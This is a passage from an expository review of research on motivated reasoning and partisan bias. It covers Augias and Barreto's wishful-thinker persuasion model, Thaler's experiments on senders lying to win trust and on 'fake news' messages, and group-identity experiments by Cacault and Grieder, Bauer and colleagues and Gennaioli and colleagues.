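Politicians who give out information often care more about what people do than what they believe. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2020) analyses a sender who wants the receiver to take a certain action and knows the receiver is a wishful thinker. The receiver's hopes change the odds by the same exponential wish factor as in Thaler's model.

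Wishful thinking can make readers easier or harder to persuade. It favours the action with the highest possible payoff and the action whose payoff depends most on the facts, because it inflates the expected payoffs of those actions most. When one action has both features, readers will choose it on weaker evidence than a Bayesian would need, and they need stronger evidence than a Bayesian would to give it up.

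Suppose that voting for an accused ally is worth 1 to a supporter if the ally is honest and −1 if the ally is corrupt, while staying at home is worth 0. A Bayesian supporter stays at home once the probability of guilt passes 50%. If g is that probability and the strength of wishful thinking is 1, a wishful supporter votes as long as:

(1 − g) × exp(1) + g × exp(−1) ≥ 1

This holds until g reaches about 73%. A rival campaign would therefore need much better evidence to keep the supporter at home, while the ally's own campaign could succeed with weaker evidence. Augias and Barreto apply the same reasoning to public health. In one of their numerical examples, a Bayesian takes a preventive treatment once the chance of being at high risk reaches 27%, while a wishful thinker waits until it reaches 69%.

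They also show how a politician can polarise voters without meaning to. In their example, three voters decide by majority whether to adopt a proposal. All want to adopt it only if it is good, but one cares mostly about adopting good proposals, one cares mostly about avoiding bad ones, and the median voter cares about both equally. The politician wants the proposal to pass whether or not it is good, and so needs the median voter, who will vote for it if the evidence makes it at least 50% likely to be good.

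If a proposal has a 30% chance of being good, the politician's best plan is to endorse it whenever it is good and in three sevenths of the cases where it is bad. A Bayesian voter who sees an endorsement then thinks the proposal is 50% likely to be good, and it passes 60% of the time. With wishful thinking at the strength Augias and Barreto plot, the same endorsement makes the enthusiast 82% sure that the proposal is good, the median voter 73% and the sceptic only 18%. If voters' preferences are spread evenly around the median, voters are most divided at the point where the politician secures a majority. They all saw the same message, so the division does not come from reading different newspapers.

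In this model, bias comes from people's hopes about outcomes that affect them. Augias and Barreto distinguish these hopes from the need to belong to a group. Their receiver has no reason to distort a belief when the facts don't change the payoff, so a newspaper reader unaffected by the politician's honesty would be unbiased. The model is therefore a better fit for voters who expect to live with the result than for people reading about a distant scandal.

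### Do people lie in order to be trusted?

All these models assume that sources understand their audience's bias and respond to it. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2023) tested this in September 2021 with 750 American social media users, half Democrats and half Republicans, including people who only leaned towards one party. Thaler made half of the participants senders and half receivers.

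Receivers first stated how likely they thought each of two answers to a factual question was. One question asked whether undocumented immigrants in Texas committed violent felonies at a rate above or below 213 per 100,000, the rate for American citizens. Senders learned the correct answer and chose a true or a false message for every belief the receiver might have stated. On some questions, senders also learned the receiver's party. Receivers then rated the probability that each message was true, and could earn more by rating accurately.

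One group of senders had a better chance of a $100 bonus if receivers rated their messages as truthful, while another group had nothing to gain from the ratings. On political questions, senders without the incentive sent false messages 21% of the time, and the incentive raised this by 7.3 percentage points. Among receivers who had stated the same belief, rewarded senders were also 7.1 points more likely to send a false message if the false answer suited the receiver's party than if the true one did. For unrewarded senders, the difference was half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

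The comparison holds the receiver's stated belief constant, so it separates catering to what people want to be true from catering to what they already think is true. The newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model cater to what readers already think. Thaler's senders catered to both, and the receiver's party influenced them about as much as a 29-point change in the receiver's belief did.

A shorter set of questions dealt more directly with politicians, asking receivers whether statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump were accurate. Rewarded senders were 21 percentage points more likely to send a false verdict when it suited the receiver's party than when it did not. The difference was 2 points for unrewarded senders. Senders did not know the receiver's earlier belief on these questions, so part of the 21-point difference may come from their guesses about what Democrats and Republicans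 already thought of the two men.

Senders might also have favoured messages that suited the receiver's party because they thought receivers expected lies to run against it. Receivers would then trust friendly messages more even without wishful thinking. Thaler ruled this explanation out in a second experiment with 500 senders and 50 receivers. A computer gave each receiver one true and one false message about whether an answer was above or below the receiver's own best guess. An unbiased receiver would find the two equally credible. Senders bet on which message the receiver would believe, but could not influence what the receiver saw. Rewarded senders were 14.5 percentage points more likely to pick the false message when it suited the receiver's party. Most senders were also willing to pay to learn the receiver's party on political questions, but fewer than half were on neutral ones. Picking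 a false message in this version deceived nobody, so the experiment is better evidence of what senders believe about partisans than of how willing they are to lie.

Senders who were not rewarded for being trusted also sent some false messages. Some of these were probably careless clicks, but senders lied more often when the falsehood suited their own party. The incentive to be trusted seems to have made senders respond to the receiver's party loyalty instead of their own.

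### Whether the audience sees through it

In Hebbar and Langbort's model, readers know the reporting rule and allow for it. At s = 0.5, if half of all politicians are corrupt, readers know that a report of "corrupt" is right only 91% of the time. Thaler's receivers did not allow for their senders' incentives, although Thaler had told them what their sender stood to gain and they had all practised the sender's role. Rewarded senders lied more than unrewarded ones, but receivers rated their messages as 0.3 points more likely to be true, a difference that could easily be chance.

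Receivers did use some of what they knew about senders. They rated political messages from members of their own party as 6 points more likely to be true, and senders did lie about 5 points less often to members of their own party. But receivers failed to recognize how wanting to be trusted affects senders.

Thaler's explanation is that senders think receivers are more biased than receivers think they are. Suppose a sender values telling the truth at 1 and a perfect rating at 10. The sender expects a trusting receiver to rate good news for the receiver's party at 100% and bad news at only 85%, which matches senders' average prediction. Replacing bad news with a lie then gains the sender 1.5 and loses 1, so the sender lies. But receivers' actual ratings imply a gap of only about 6 points, so a lie would gain about 0.6, which is less than the value of telling the truth. A receiver who knows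 the gap is this small, and assumes the sender knows it too, has good reason to expect the truth.

The senders therefore lied partly because they overestimated how much receivers favored good news for their own party. They predicted that receivers with no prior leaning would rate such news 30 points above bad news, but the actual gap was 11 points, and some of that came from what receivers already believed. Thaler suggests that correcting this mistake could reduce the supply of false messages, even if partisans stayed just as biased.

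Receivers may also have preferred not to be suspicious. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet had people read messages from senders who could hide unfavourable facts, so a careful reader should have suspected the worst. People were less suspicious than in a neutral setting when the worst would have reflected badly on themselves, but no more suspicious when suspicion would have flattered them. If party loyalty works like self-regard, which the experiment did not test, supporters would be slow to ask what a friendly newspaper had left out about their own politician.

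Thaler's senders were strangers who never had to deal with a receiver after the receiver had learned the truth. A newspaper deals with the same readers for years, and they will find out that some of its smears were false. Thaler thinks readers might then learn to distrust the paper, or the paper might go on telling them what they want to hear. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of the news market, readers already know roughly how slanted each paper is and buy it anyway.

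## Does belonging to a group by itself bias beliefs about it?

When supporters of a real party rate its politicians highly, they could be drawing an honest conclusion from years of one-sided experience.

Researchers can remove this history by sorting strangers into two groups at random. Neither group is then likely to be cleverer or more honest, and both have seen the same evidence, so someone who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to rate their own group higher. If people still favour their own group, the cause must be membership itself or something the experimenter attached to it.

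### A contest between strangers

In *How Group Identification Distorts Beliefs*, Cacault and Grieder (2019) tested this with 192 students at the University of Lausanne. The students took a 24-question intelligence test, made up mostly of visual patterns, and did not learn any scores. In most sessions, they belonged to random groups of four, each with a rival group. Each student estimated the probability that the other three members of their group had together outscored three members of the rival group. The estimate left out the student's own score so that overconfidence in their own intelligence would not raise it. Because the groups were random and no one knew the scores, an unbiased estimate was 50%.

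Some students knew only that they were in a group and would earn a bonus if it beat its rival on the test. Others also did tasks meant to build attachment to their group. They cut out paper shapes for a group flag, then worked together to shrink a circle in the rival group's colour by clicking on a screen, and later to enlarge one in their own. They never spoke to each other, and the tasks revealed nothing useful about anyone's intelligence. Students in the control sessions heard nothing about groups and compared three random people called X, Y and Z with three others called A, B and C.

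The payment rule gave students a reason to be truthful. Each student stated the percentage chance that their group had outscored its rival, and the computer drew a number between 0 and 100. If the number was at least as high as the student's percentage, the student played a lottery with that drawn chance of winning 2 Swiss francs. If it was lower, the student won the 2 francs only if the group had outscored its rival. Suppose a student thought the chance was 50% but claimed 61%. If the computer drew 55, the student would have a 50% chance of winning through the group instead of a 55% chance in the lottery. Understating the chance would also reduce the student's chance of winning.

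The penalty for exaggerating the group's chances was tiny, however. The draw falls between 50 and 61 only 11% of the time, and the student's chance of winning is then 5.5 percentage points lower on average. The expected loss is 0.11 × 0.055 × 2 francs, or slightly over one centime. These students had about as little to lose by exaggerating as most voters have by holding a false political belief.

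The average answer was 54.9% in the control sessions, 60.8% among students who only knew they had a group, and 60.6% among those who had also done the shared tasks. If groups had no effect, differences from the control sessions this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The control students had no good reason to favour X, Y and Z but did so by almost 5 points, perhaps because some found the payment rule confusing. Membership therefore accounts for about 6 of the 11 points by which group members exceeded the honest answer. In the formula for biased updating, this effect corresponds to a wish factor of about 1.3, much smaller than the 3 in the bribery example.

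### Good and bad news about the group

The students then received three pieces of evidence. For each one, the computer picked three questions from the test and showed which group had done better on them, breaking ties at random. The students reported their belief again after each piece. Good news for one group was bad news for its rival, so students in each condition received equal amounts of both.

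Cacault and Grieder estimated how much weight students gave to each kind of news. A weight of 1 is the Bayesian response, and a lower weight means students reacted too little.

| Students | Weight on good news | Weight on bad news |
|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0.46 | 1.41 |
| Group only | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| Group and shared tasks | 1.37 | 0.58 |

Students who had done the shared tasks gave good news about three times as much weight as control students did, and bad news less than half as much. The difference was statistically significant for good news (p = 0.040) but not quite for bad news (p = 0.085). When Cacault and Grieder adjusted for age, sex, test score and attitude to risk, the p-values rose to 0.050 and 0.174. The evidence that group members overreact to good news is therefore modest, and the evidence that they discount bad news is weak. Part of each difference comes from the control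 students, who underreacted to good news and overreacted to bad.

Students who had done the shared tasks still put their group's chances above 50% on average after all three pieces of news. The estimates of students who had a group but did no shared tasks gradually fell to the level of the control students' estimates. Cacault and Grieder conclude that stronger identification makes the bias last longer. But the weights in the table are similar for the two kinds of group member. The weights for students with a group but no shared tasks are less precise, and do not differ significantly from those of control students. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the tasks changed how students updated.

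Group members earned a bonus if their group won the test, while control students earned theirs for their individual rank. Hoping for the money may have biased group members' beliefs, as it did in Mayraz's experiment on asset prices. Cacault and Grieder concede that this could explain the higher initial beliefs, but reply that it cannot explain why the bias lasted longer after the shared tasks, since members in both group conditions had the same bonus at stake. That reply depends on the difference between the two conditions, which is one of the least certain results. Running the experiment without a group bonus would be a better way to rule out this explanation.

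If the money doesn't explain the results, they suggest that an identity payoff can form within an hour among people with no shared past. They don't show whether the bias comes from thinking well of one's own group or badly of the other. Students judged which group had done better, so overrating their own group and underrating the rival would both lead to the same answer. Real parties may produce a stronger bias, because people have been loyal to them for longer, or a weaker one, because people know much more about them.

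### A belief or a bet?

The payment rule allows another explanation. Students who named a high percentage were choosing to rely on their group instead of a lottery, and some may have enjoyed winning with their group. Suppose a prize felt 11% better when the group had won it. A student who put the group's chances at 54.9% would then name 54.9 × 1.11, or about 61%. This would explain the whole effect of membership without any bias in belief.

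Football fans' loyalties affect both their beliefs about matches and how much they value winning a bet. *Identity and Economic Incentives* (Donkor, Goette and colleagues, 2023) reports betting experiments in Kenya and the United Kingdom with people who either supported one of the teams or were neutral. Fans were too optimistic about outcomes that suited their loyalties, and bet much more on them than on similar matches in which they had no favourite. But the researchers estimated that beliefs explained only 30% to 44% of the difference between supporters' and neutral observers' bets. They attributed the rest to preferences, as people valued winnings from outcomes that went against their loyalties 9% to 27% less than other winnings.

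Suppose a fan thinks their team has a 50% chance of losing, and can bet £10 on a defeat to win £10. If £10 won by betting against the team feels like only £8, the bet is worth 0.5 × £8 − 0.5 × £10 = −£1 to the fan, who refuses it. An observer might wrongly conclude that the fan was too optimistic about the team. According to UniDistance Suisse's *Der Preis der Identität*, this reluctance is stronger when the team is playing badly, and correcting fans' beliefs alone would not remove the distortion in their betting.

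The football study only partly matches the Lausanne experiment. It found that people dislike winning money by betting against their team, but the Lausanne students never had a chance to bet against their group. Among students who had a group but no shared tasks, the bias also faded as the evidence came in, which a constant taste for winning with the group would not explain. A supporter who refuses to bet that an allied politician will be convicted may still expect a conviction, so researchers who infer beliefs from bets could overstate how biased those beliefs are.

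### Where partisans' bias comes in

Bauer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Group Identity and Belief Formation*, studied real Democrats and Republicans. They separately measured people's initial beliefs, which sources they chose, and how much weight they gave new information.

In the week before the 2020 presidential election, 1,005 Americans forecast the unemployment rate and the country's public health ranking for September 2021 under each possible winner. They earned $10 for each correct forecast. 45% expected unemployment to rise if the other side's candidate won, compared with 21% if their own did. For the health ranking, 59% expected a decline under the other side's candidate and 10% under their own. These gaps are weak evidence of bias, since people may choose a party because they think its policies work.

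A marble game left less room for honest disagreement. A computer picked one of two cups, one with two green marbles and one yellow, the other with two yellow and one green. Participants saw one marble and guessed which cup it came from. Three months later, 740 of them estimated how often Democrats and Republicans had guessed correctly. Democrats and Republicans had each been right 67% of the time, but on average participants rated their own party's accuracy 5.5 percentage points higher than the other's.

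Bauer and colleagues found that people would pay much more to avoid the other side's news than to get their own side's. They gave participants $3, some of which they could spend to improve their chances of getting one news article instead of another. Participants spent 14.9% of the money, or about 45 cents, to get an article from a neutral source instead of one from the other side's media. They spent only 2.8% to get their own side's article instead of a neutral one, which was not significantly different from zero. When the experimenters hid the outlets' names, spending to avoid the other side's article fell by half, to 7.4%. Participants could still see each article's title and a short preview, which may explain the remaining spending.

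In the marble game, participants could pay to see a marble for themselves instead of another person's guess. They spent 14.9% of a 40-cent budget to avoid a guess from the other party and 8.2% to avoid one from their own. The experimenters told half of them that the two parties were equally accurate. This half still spent 13.7% to avoid the other party's guess, but only 1.2% to avoid their own party's.

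Bauer and colleagues attribute this to what they call source utility, a liking or dislike for a source regardless of what it reports. The identity payoff in Hebbar and Langbort's model instead depends on the conclusion a reader reaches. A Republican who pays to avoid a Democrat's guess about a cup is not protecting a flattering belief, since neither colour reflects well or badly on anyone. Partisans could therefore end up with one-sided beliefs about politicians because they dislike listening to the other side, even if they get no reward from the beliefs themselves.

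People also updated differently on news than on marbles. When participants read one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, their original forecasts accounted for 62% to 80% of their revised ones. Hiding the outlets' names made no difference. Bauer and colleagues explain this with a model in which people use their existing belief to interpret an ambiguous article, then count that belief again when they update. If two articles are each as reliable as the prior, a Bayesian gives the prior a weight of one third, while the reader in this model gives it two thirds. This form of confirmation bias does not require party loyalty.

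Party loyalty affected people's judgments even in a task about marbles, where the evidence was not ambiguous. Participants saw a marble and two other people's guesses, and gave 33% more weight to guesses from their own party. When one guess agreed with their marble and the other did not, they should have trusted the marble. They went against it 27% of the time when the conflicting guess came from their own party, and 17.5% of the time when it came from the other party. Learning that both parties were equally accurate did not significantly change the weights. Bauer and colleagues take this as evidence of source utility, though some participants may not have believed what the experimenters told them.

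The study also randomly assigned participants to be "circles" or "triangles", but only to measure their sensitivity to group membership. Participants divided $6 between two other people, and the 37% who gave more to someone with their own shape also showed more party bias. They estimated their own party's accuracy in the marble game at 63.5% and the other party's at 56.2%, a gap of 7.3 points. For everyone else the gap was 4.5 points. A general sensitivity to groups may therefore add to party bias, but participants who didn't favour their own shape still rated their own party as more accurate.

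### When the party label made no clear difference

Dickinson and Villeval (2025), in *Belief Updating About Moral Norms*, expected partisans to give more weight to evidence connected with their own party. They recruited 225 Democrats and 225 Republicans, who flipped a coin ten times in private and earned ten cents for each head they reported, so they could cheat. The participants then judged whether statements about other people's attitudes to such cheating were true. One statement was that most people in a survey thought it unacceptable to report extra heads. Depending on the condition, the statement described those people as Democrats, Republicans or simply individuals.

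After giving a first opinion of each statement, participants saw four signals about whether it was true or false, each 75% accurate. Each signal was therefore as strong as the bribery story, but participants gave each one only about 60% of the proper weight. At that weight, one signal of "true" would move someone from even odds to about 66% instead of 75%. Participants were equally cautious about signals of "true" and "false".

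The party in the statement had no clear effect on these weights. Participants who saw statements about both parties gave signals about their own party roughly 6% more weight, with a margin of error from about 17% less to 29% more. The data therefore fit poorly with a large effect but don't rule out a modest one.

The result does not directly contradict the marble game, where the information came from members of a party. In Dickinson and Villeval's experiment, the statements were about a party but the signals did not come from members of one, so a participant who disliked hearing from the other party had no opposing source to ignore.

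The experiment concerns whether members of each party tolerate dishonesty, so partisans with an identity payoff should readily accept evidence that their own side disapproves of cheating and that the other side allows it. However, the main comparison could miss this bias because it combines flattering and unflattering signals about each party. If people overreact to one kind and underreact to the other, the two errors could cancel out.

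Dickinson and Villeval also compared signals by how much they conflicted with what participants already thought most people found acceptable. Participants who thought most people disapproved of cheating gave less weight to signals that others tolerated it when those signals were about the other party. An identity payoff predicts the opposite, since believing that the other party tolerates cheating should be satisfying. But Dickinson and Villeval did not plan this analysis in advance, and the coin game was worth at most a dollar a round. People may not feel that their party's reputation depends on what its members think of cheating for such small sums.

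### Bias without a reward for belief

Group membership could also distort beliefs even if the distorted beliefs are no more pleasant to hold. *Identity, Beliefs, and Political Conflict* (Bonomi, Gennaioli and Tabellini, 2021) argues that people identify with whichever of their groups is in the most noticeable conflict with another, and then shift their beliefs towards that group's stereotype. The stereotype exaggerates whatever distinguishes the group from its rival, so it may not match what most members think. Identifying with the group brings its characteristic facts and arguments to mind and makes others harder to recall.

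The resulting belief is:

belief = own undistorted belief + θ × (own group's average − rival group's average)

The averages are the groups' undistorted beliefs, and θ is the strength of the distortion. Bonomi and colleagues apply the formula to policies such as immigration and taxes, but it can also describe beliefs about politicians. Suppose supporters of a party think on average that 30% of its politicians take bribes, while opponents think 50% do. If θ is 0.5, a typical supporter who starts to identify with the party moves to 30 + 0.5 × (30 − 50) = 20%. A typical opponent moves to 50 + 0.5 × (50 − 30) = 60%. The gap grows from 20 points to 40, although nobody has learned anything or benefited from the change.

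θ accounts for the way stereotypes reinforce themselves. People compare the two groups as they are after the distortion, so each side's exaggeration makes the other look more different. If each person shifts by a fraction χ of this enlarged gap, then θ = χ/(1 − 2χ). In the example, each side moved 10 points, which is a quarter of the final 40-point gap, so χ is one quarter. The feedback converges only if χ is less than one half.

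Bonomi and colleagues deliberately leave self-esteem out of the model. They accept that belonging to a high-status group can make people feel good, but point out that people often identify with underdogs, so status cannot be the only reason people identify with a group. Stereotypes can also produce unpleasant beliefs, as when lower-class voters in the model identify with their class and become too pessimistic about their future income. Pride would not explain this pessimism, though a wish to argue for redistribution might.

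The theory does not easily explain the bias among the Lausanne students. Groups formed at random should not differ in their average undistorted belief about which one did better on the test. The term in brackets is then zero, and so is the predicted bias. If the students' answers reflected their beliefs, something other than this kind of stereotype must have raised their opinion of their own group, whether group pride or hope of the bonus. Stereotypes could still account for much of the bias among supporters of real parties, who disagree about a great deal even before they are reminded of their party.

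### Naming an enemy

Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026), in *Us vs Them*, tested the theory on 12,960 Americans by changing the order of a survey. Participants answered ten questions about economic and cultural issues, four on facts, such as whether income inequality had grown and how often immigrants commit crimes, and six on policies. They also chose the group that they and people like them found most threatening. The economic list of groups included billionaires who evade taxes, trade union activists and people who claim benefits instead of working. The cultural list included evangelicals, supporters of the National Rifle Association and supporters of Black Lives Matter.

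The control group named its enemies after answering the ten questions, while other participants named an economic or a cultural enemy first. No participant received news or arguments, so a difference in answers between the groups could not come from how they handled new evidence.

Naming an economic enemy first widened the overall gap between economic progressives and conservatives by 20%, while naming a cultural enemy first widened the gap between cultural progressives and conservatives by 10%. Gennaioli and colleagues also looked separately at facts and policies in each area, and found increases of 8% to 35%. The effects also appeared among independents and remained after adjustment for party, so reminders of party loyalty are unlikely to be the main cause.

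Groups moved further apart on questions where they already disagreed more in the control group, which also fits the stereotype theory. On a scale from 0 to 10, each extra point of existing disagreement went with an extra shift in each group's average answer of about 0.16 points in the economic version and about 0.06 points in the cultural version. There would be no obvious reason for this pattern if naming an enemy had only made people angry or careless.

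Some people's answers also became more progressive or more conservative depending on which conflict they had in mind. People who were progressive on culture but conservative on economics gave more progressive answers overall than people with the opposite combination when both had named a cultural enemy first. This difference almost disappeared among those who had named an economic enemy first.

Thinking about an enemy did not always divide people. Among participants who expected their group and the enemy to disagree on fewer than three of the ten questions, the gap between progressives and conservatives was 39% smaller than among comparable people in the control group. Among the rest, it was 21% larger. This comparison is less secure than the main one because participants were not randomly assigned to expect more or less disagreement. Gennaioli and colleagues tried to correct for this by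 matching participants with people in the control group who held similarly extreme views.

Participants in the experiment who named an enemy first also described both groups, and before each question they said whether the two groups would disagree about it. Some may have taken this as a cue to answer as a loyal member of their group would. Gennaioli and colleagues think this unlikely, because few participants could have guessed such a detailed set of predictions. But people could give the answer they associated with their own side without knowing the theory.

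The results also don't rule out a reward for belief. Naming an enemy could make people care more about their group, which would raise the identity weight in Hebbar and Langbort's model. If people enjoy agreeing with their own side, as Kahan's account suggests, their beliefs would also move furthest on the questions that divide the groups most. The experiment does show that group conflict can change what people report believing without any new evidence. A model in which loyalty only affects how people interpret news would not predict this change.

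None of the ten questions was about a politician. A sharper test between the two explanations would use a party whose supporters think their own leaders more corrupt than outsiders do. The stereotype theory predicts that reminding these supporters of their party will make them judge their leaders more harshly, while an identity payoff based on pride predicts that it will make them more forgiving.

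## Can motivated judgement be told apart from honest disagreement?

Supporters of real parties, unlike members of randomly assigned groups, come to an experiment after years of hearing political news and arguments. Suppose a survey finds that supporters of a politician accused of bribery doubt the accusation, while opponents believe it. Motivated reasoning would produce this result, but so would honest differences in what people already believed or whom they trust.

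### One result, two explanations

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call the difficulty of telling motivated judgement from honest disagreement the observational equivalence problem. They argue that it affects most research on why Democrats and Republicans disagree about global warming. In their model, a person has a best guess, a level of confidence in it, and an opinion of how credible any new information is. Suppose someone thinks humans have caused 20% of recent warming and reads a report that puts the figure at 100%. If they trust the report as much as their own belief, they move to 60%. If they give their own belief nine times as much weight, they move only to 28%.

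The second reader looks stubborn but may still want only the truth. According to Druckman and McGrath, people motivated by accuracy must judge a report's credibility without regard to what they already believe about the question, but they need not trust it to any particular degree.

In one study, researchers told people that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. The message persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. Knowledgeable Republicans may have been better at defending a conclusion they liked, or they could equally have already decided not to trust climate scientists.

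Even people whose views shift away from a message's position may be reasoning honestly. In another study, Republicans read one of eight appeals for government action on climate change, each from a former congressman. None of the appeals increased their support for action, and three reduced it. Druckman and McGrath point out that a listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposing interests should do the opposite of what the speaker advises. If a politician backs 40 of every 100 policies that would be good for the listener and 60 of every 100 that would be bad, an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2/3. A listener who thought a policy was equally likely to be good or bad should then lower the probability that it is good to 40%.

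The two explanations have different remedies. If supporters distrust the newspaper that accused their politician, the same evidence from a source they trust should persuade them. If they are protecting the party, persuading them would require changing what they stand to lose by believing the story. Asking them how much they trust the newspaper would not show which explanation is right, because in Little's model the wish to think well of a politician also produces distrust of the press.

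Druckman and McGrath conclude that the climate research contains little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning, which is different from concluding that it is rare. They mostly treat a directional motive as a wish to keep one's existing belief. But an identity payoff can conflict with an existing belief, as it does for the disillusioned supporter who suspects an ally, so an identity motive is sometimes easier to detect than their argument suggests.

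### Do careful thinkers show more bias?

The same problem affects the claim that clever partisans are the most biased, which Kahan and colleagues supported with their table of gun-control figures. In an earlier study, Kahan gave people a short reasoning test. He told some of them that people who accept climate change tend to score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. People on the left thought the test more valid when told that those who accept climate change score higher, and people on the right when told that sceptics do. The split was widest among those who had scored best.

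Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) object in *Bayesian or biased?* that this kind of experiment changes two things at once. Information that embarrasses a person's party usually also conflicts with what that person already believes, and such a conflict can affect reasoning even outside politics. People's ratings of evidence can also be a poor guide to what they believe. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, heavy coffee drinkers who criticised research linking coffee to a disease still changed their estimates of their own risk substantially.

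Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs directly. They showed 501 Americans 16 political statements. Half the statements favoured each party, and half were true. One was that wages had risen in Barack Obama's last four years as president. Participants rated the chance that each statement was true, saw the word TRUE or FALSE, and later rated the statements again. They knew the word was right two times out of three. Someone who began at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, and saw TRUE should have moved to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

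Participants also answered seven questions with tempting wrong answers, a common measure of analytic thinking. High scorers ended up closer to the Bayesian answer, although the relationship was weak. Low scorers tended to move too far on signals unfavourable to their party and not far enough on favourable ones. High scorers mostly lacked this tilt against their own party and were close to the Bayesian answer on both kinds of signal. They therefore responded relatively more to favourable signals than low scorers did, which looks like Kahan's pattern if accuracy is ignored.

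In a second study, 1,004 participants estimated how reliable the signals were, and Tappin and colleagues used those estimates to calculate the right answer. This time almost everyone changed their beliefs too little, but high scorers again came closer to the right answer.

Neither study found much party bias among participants as a whole. This is evidence against a strong general bias, but the conditions left little room for bias to appear. People have few excuses for ignoring a signal when they know how reliable it is, and Tappin and colleagues note that their statements were less contentious than ones about gun control or affirmative action. The second study could also completely miss bias in how partisans judge a signal's reliability. If they thought signals less reliable whenever they disliked them, the calculation would use that judgement and count the small change in belief as correct.

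### A message that should teach nothing

Thaler avoids these problems in the experiment behind *The Fake News Effect*. Every honest participant should respond to its messages in the same way, whatever they believed beforehand. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Obama took office, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. The procedure had three steps:

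1. The participant names a median, a number they think is equally likely to be above or below the right answer. Suppose they say 50.
2. A message says that the answer is greater or less than 50. It comes from one of two sources picked at random. True News always tells the truth and Fake News always lies, but the participant does not know which source sent the message.
3. The participant states the probability that the message came from True News.

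Suppose the message is "greater". True News sends it if the answer is above 50, which the participant has just said is 50% likely. Fake News sends it if the answer is below 50, which is also 50% likely. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message gives no evidence about which source sent it. The same is true of "less".

Strong prior beliefs do not invalidate the test. A Republican who feels sure that crime soared under Obama might guess 70, and the message would then compare the correct answer with 70. General errors such as underreacting to evidence do not invalidate it either, because they affect both messages equally. But a Republican who wants crime to have risen will like the message "greater" and may trust it more as a result. Thaler's formula models this as a response to an imaginary signal, and in this test the reader has no other signal to respond to.

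Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 with 987 Americans who passed checks on their attention and understanding. The main analysis used the 897 who preferred one party to the other. Nine topics were political, including climate change, gun laws, refugees and racial discrimination. On these topics, participants thought messages that favoured their party were 9 percentage points (standard error 0.6) more likely to be true than messages that did not. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics taken separately.

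The gap was wider among stronger partisans. Participants had rated each party from 0 to 100, and Thaler's estimates imply a gap of about 4 points for someone with almost no preference and 14 for someone who gave one party 100 and the other 0. Thaler also asked three neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. Participants trusted friendly political messages about 4 points more than neutral ones, and unfriendly messages about 5 points less, so they were too ready both to accept good news and to reject bad news.

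Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics, but not on neutral ones. Fake News messages always point away from the truth, so someone whose guess is too high is told that the answer is even higher. People who trusted these messages more had probably made their original mistake in the direction they wanted to believe. This supports Little's warning that apparent priors may come from directional motives.

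### How big is a nine-point gap?

If participants had given friendly messages a 54.5% chance of being true and unfriendly messages a 45.5% chance, moving from even odds to 54.5% would require a likelihood ratio of 54.5/45.5, or about 1.2. The real averages were higher, at about 62% and 53%, but they give almost the same ratio. Participants therefore acted as though they had also received a weak signal that the friendly message was true.

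This distortion is small compared with the opponent's wish factor of 3 in the bribery example, but it could build up. If a wish distorts every piece of news by a factor of 1.2, six pieces multiply the odds by about 3. Whether this happens outside the laboratory depends on how much real information the news contains. Thaler expects partisans who receive precise information to move closer together despite the bias.

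Participants had little financial reason to resist the distortion. Someone who thought the chance was 50% but reported 60% would have lost at most about one cent on average.

Thaler repeated the experiment in July 2019 with new participants, 982 of whom preferred one party. The gap was 7.1 points on questions worded exactly as before and 3.5 points on other political questions, some of them new. Both results support the original finding but suggest that 9 points is nearer the top of the range than the middle. The question about crime under Obama, which bears most directly on a politician's record, no longer gave a statistically significant result, and neither did the questions about gender and the media.

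### Could honest people produce the same gap?

The test depends on participants naming their true median. If someone says 50 but thinks there is an 80% chance that the answer is higher, the message "greater" has a likelihood ratio of 4, and they are right to trust it. Even a small error could produce the whole effect. An honest Republican who named a number with a 54.5% chance of being too low would trust "greater" at 54.5% and "less" at 45.5%, a gap as large as the one attributed to motivated judgement.

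Random mistakes in the numbers participants named would cancel out, so mistakes could explain the result only if those numbers leaned away from what each participant's party would like. Thaler suggests this could happen if people answered quickly at first, then thought harder on the second screen and reached a view closer to their party's. But they spent 14.6 seconds on friendly messages and 14.8 on unfriendly ones, so they did not seem to think harder about news they liked.

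Some people may also have given an average instead of a median, which matters if they think a few extreme answers are possible. Thaler checked this using the 32% of political guesses that lay exactly halfway between the participant's own upper and lower bounds. The gap was about as large for these guesses as for the rest.

Participants may have misunderstood "Fake News", a phrase with a political meaning in 2018. If they thought this source sent true and false messages at random, the prediction would not change, because "greater" would still be equally likely from either source. It would change if they thought Fake News was hostile to their party. Suppose a Democrat expected 59% of its messages to be unfriendly to Democrats. An unfriendly message would then be a reason to suspect that it came from Fake News, and a completely honest Democrat would show a gap of about 9 points.

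Thaler asked half the participants for a second guess to test whether they mistakenly thought Fake News usually attacks their party. Someone who thinks this should learn more from a friendly message than from an unfriendly one, even when they consider both equally likely to be true. Participants who gave two messages the same rating followed them about equally often, but Thaler concedes that the data are too imprecise to rule out a few people with this misunderstanding. The concern is more serious because the effect is small, so a slight misunderstanding would be enough to produce it.

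The bias affected participants' second guesses as well as their opinions about sources. Participants were more likely to revise their answers toward a friendly message, even though neither message contained any information for them. People whose guesses were already unusual were also more likely to follow a message that moved them further from the average, so opinions can spread apart even when nobody has learned anything.

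### Judging fellow partisans and opponents

Most of Thaler's topics concern facts about the country, but one, which Thaler calls party performance, is about how well Democrats and Republicans had done on the experiment's own questions. In an earlier group of 100 people, Democrats had averaged 72.4 points and Republicans 70.8. Half the participants learned the Democrats' average and guessed the Republicans', and the other half did the reverse.

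| Participants preferred | Score they were told | Average guess | Lead they gave their own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Democrats 72.4 | Republicans 61.9 | 10.5 |
| Democrats | Republicans 70.8 | Democrats 73.3 | 2.4 |
| Republicans | Republicans 70.8 | Democrats 64.7 | 6.2 |
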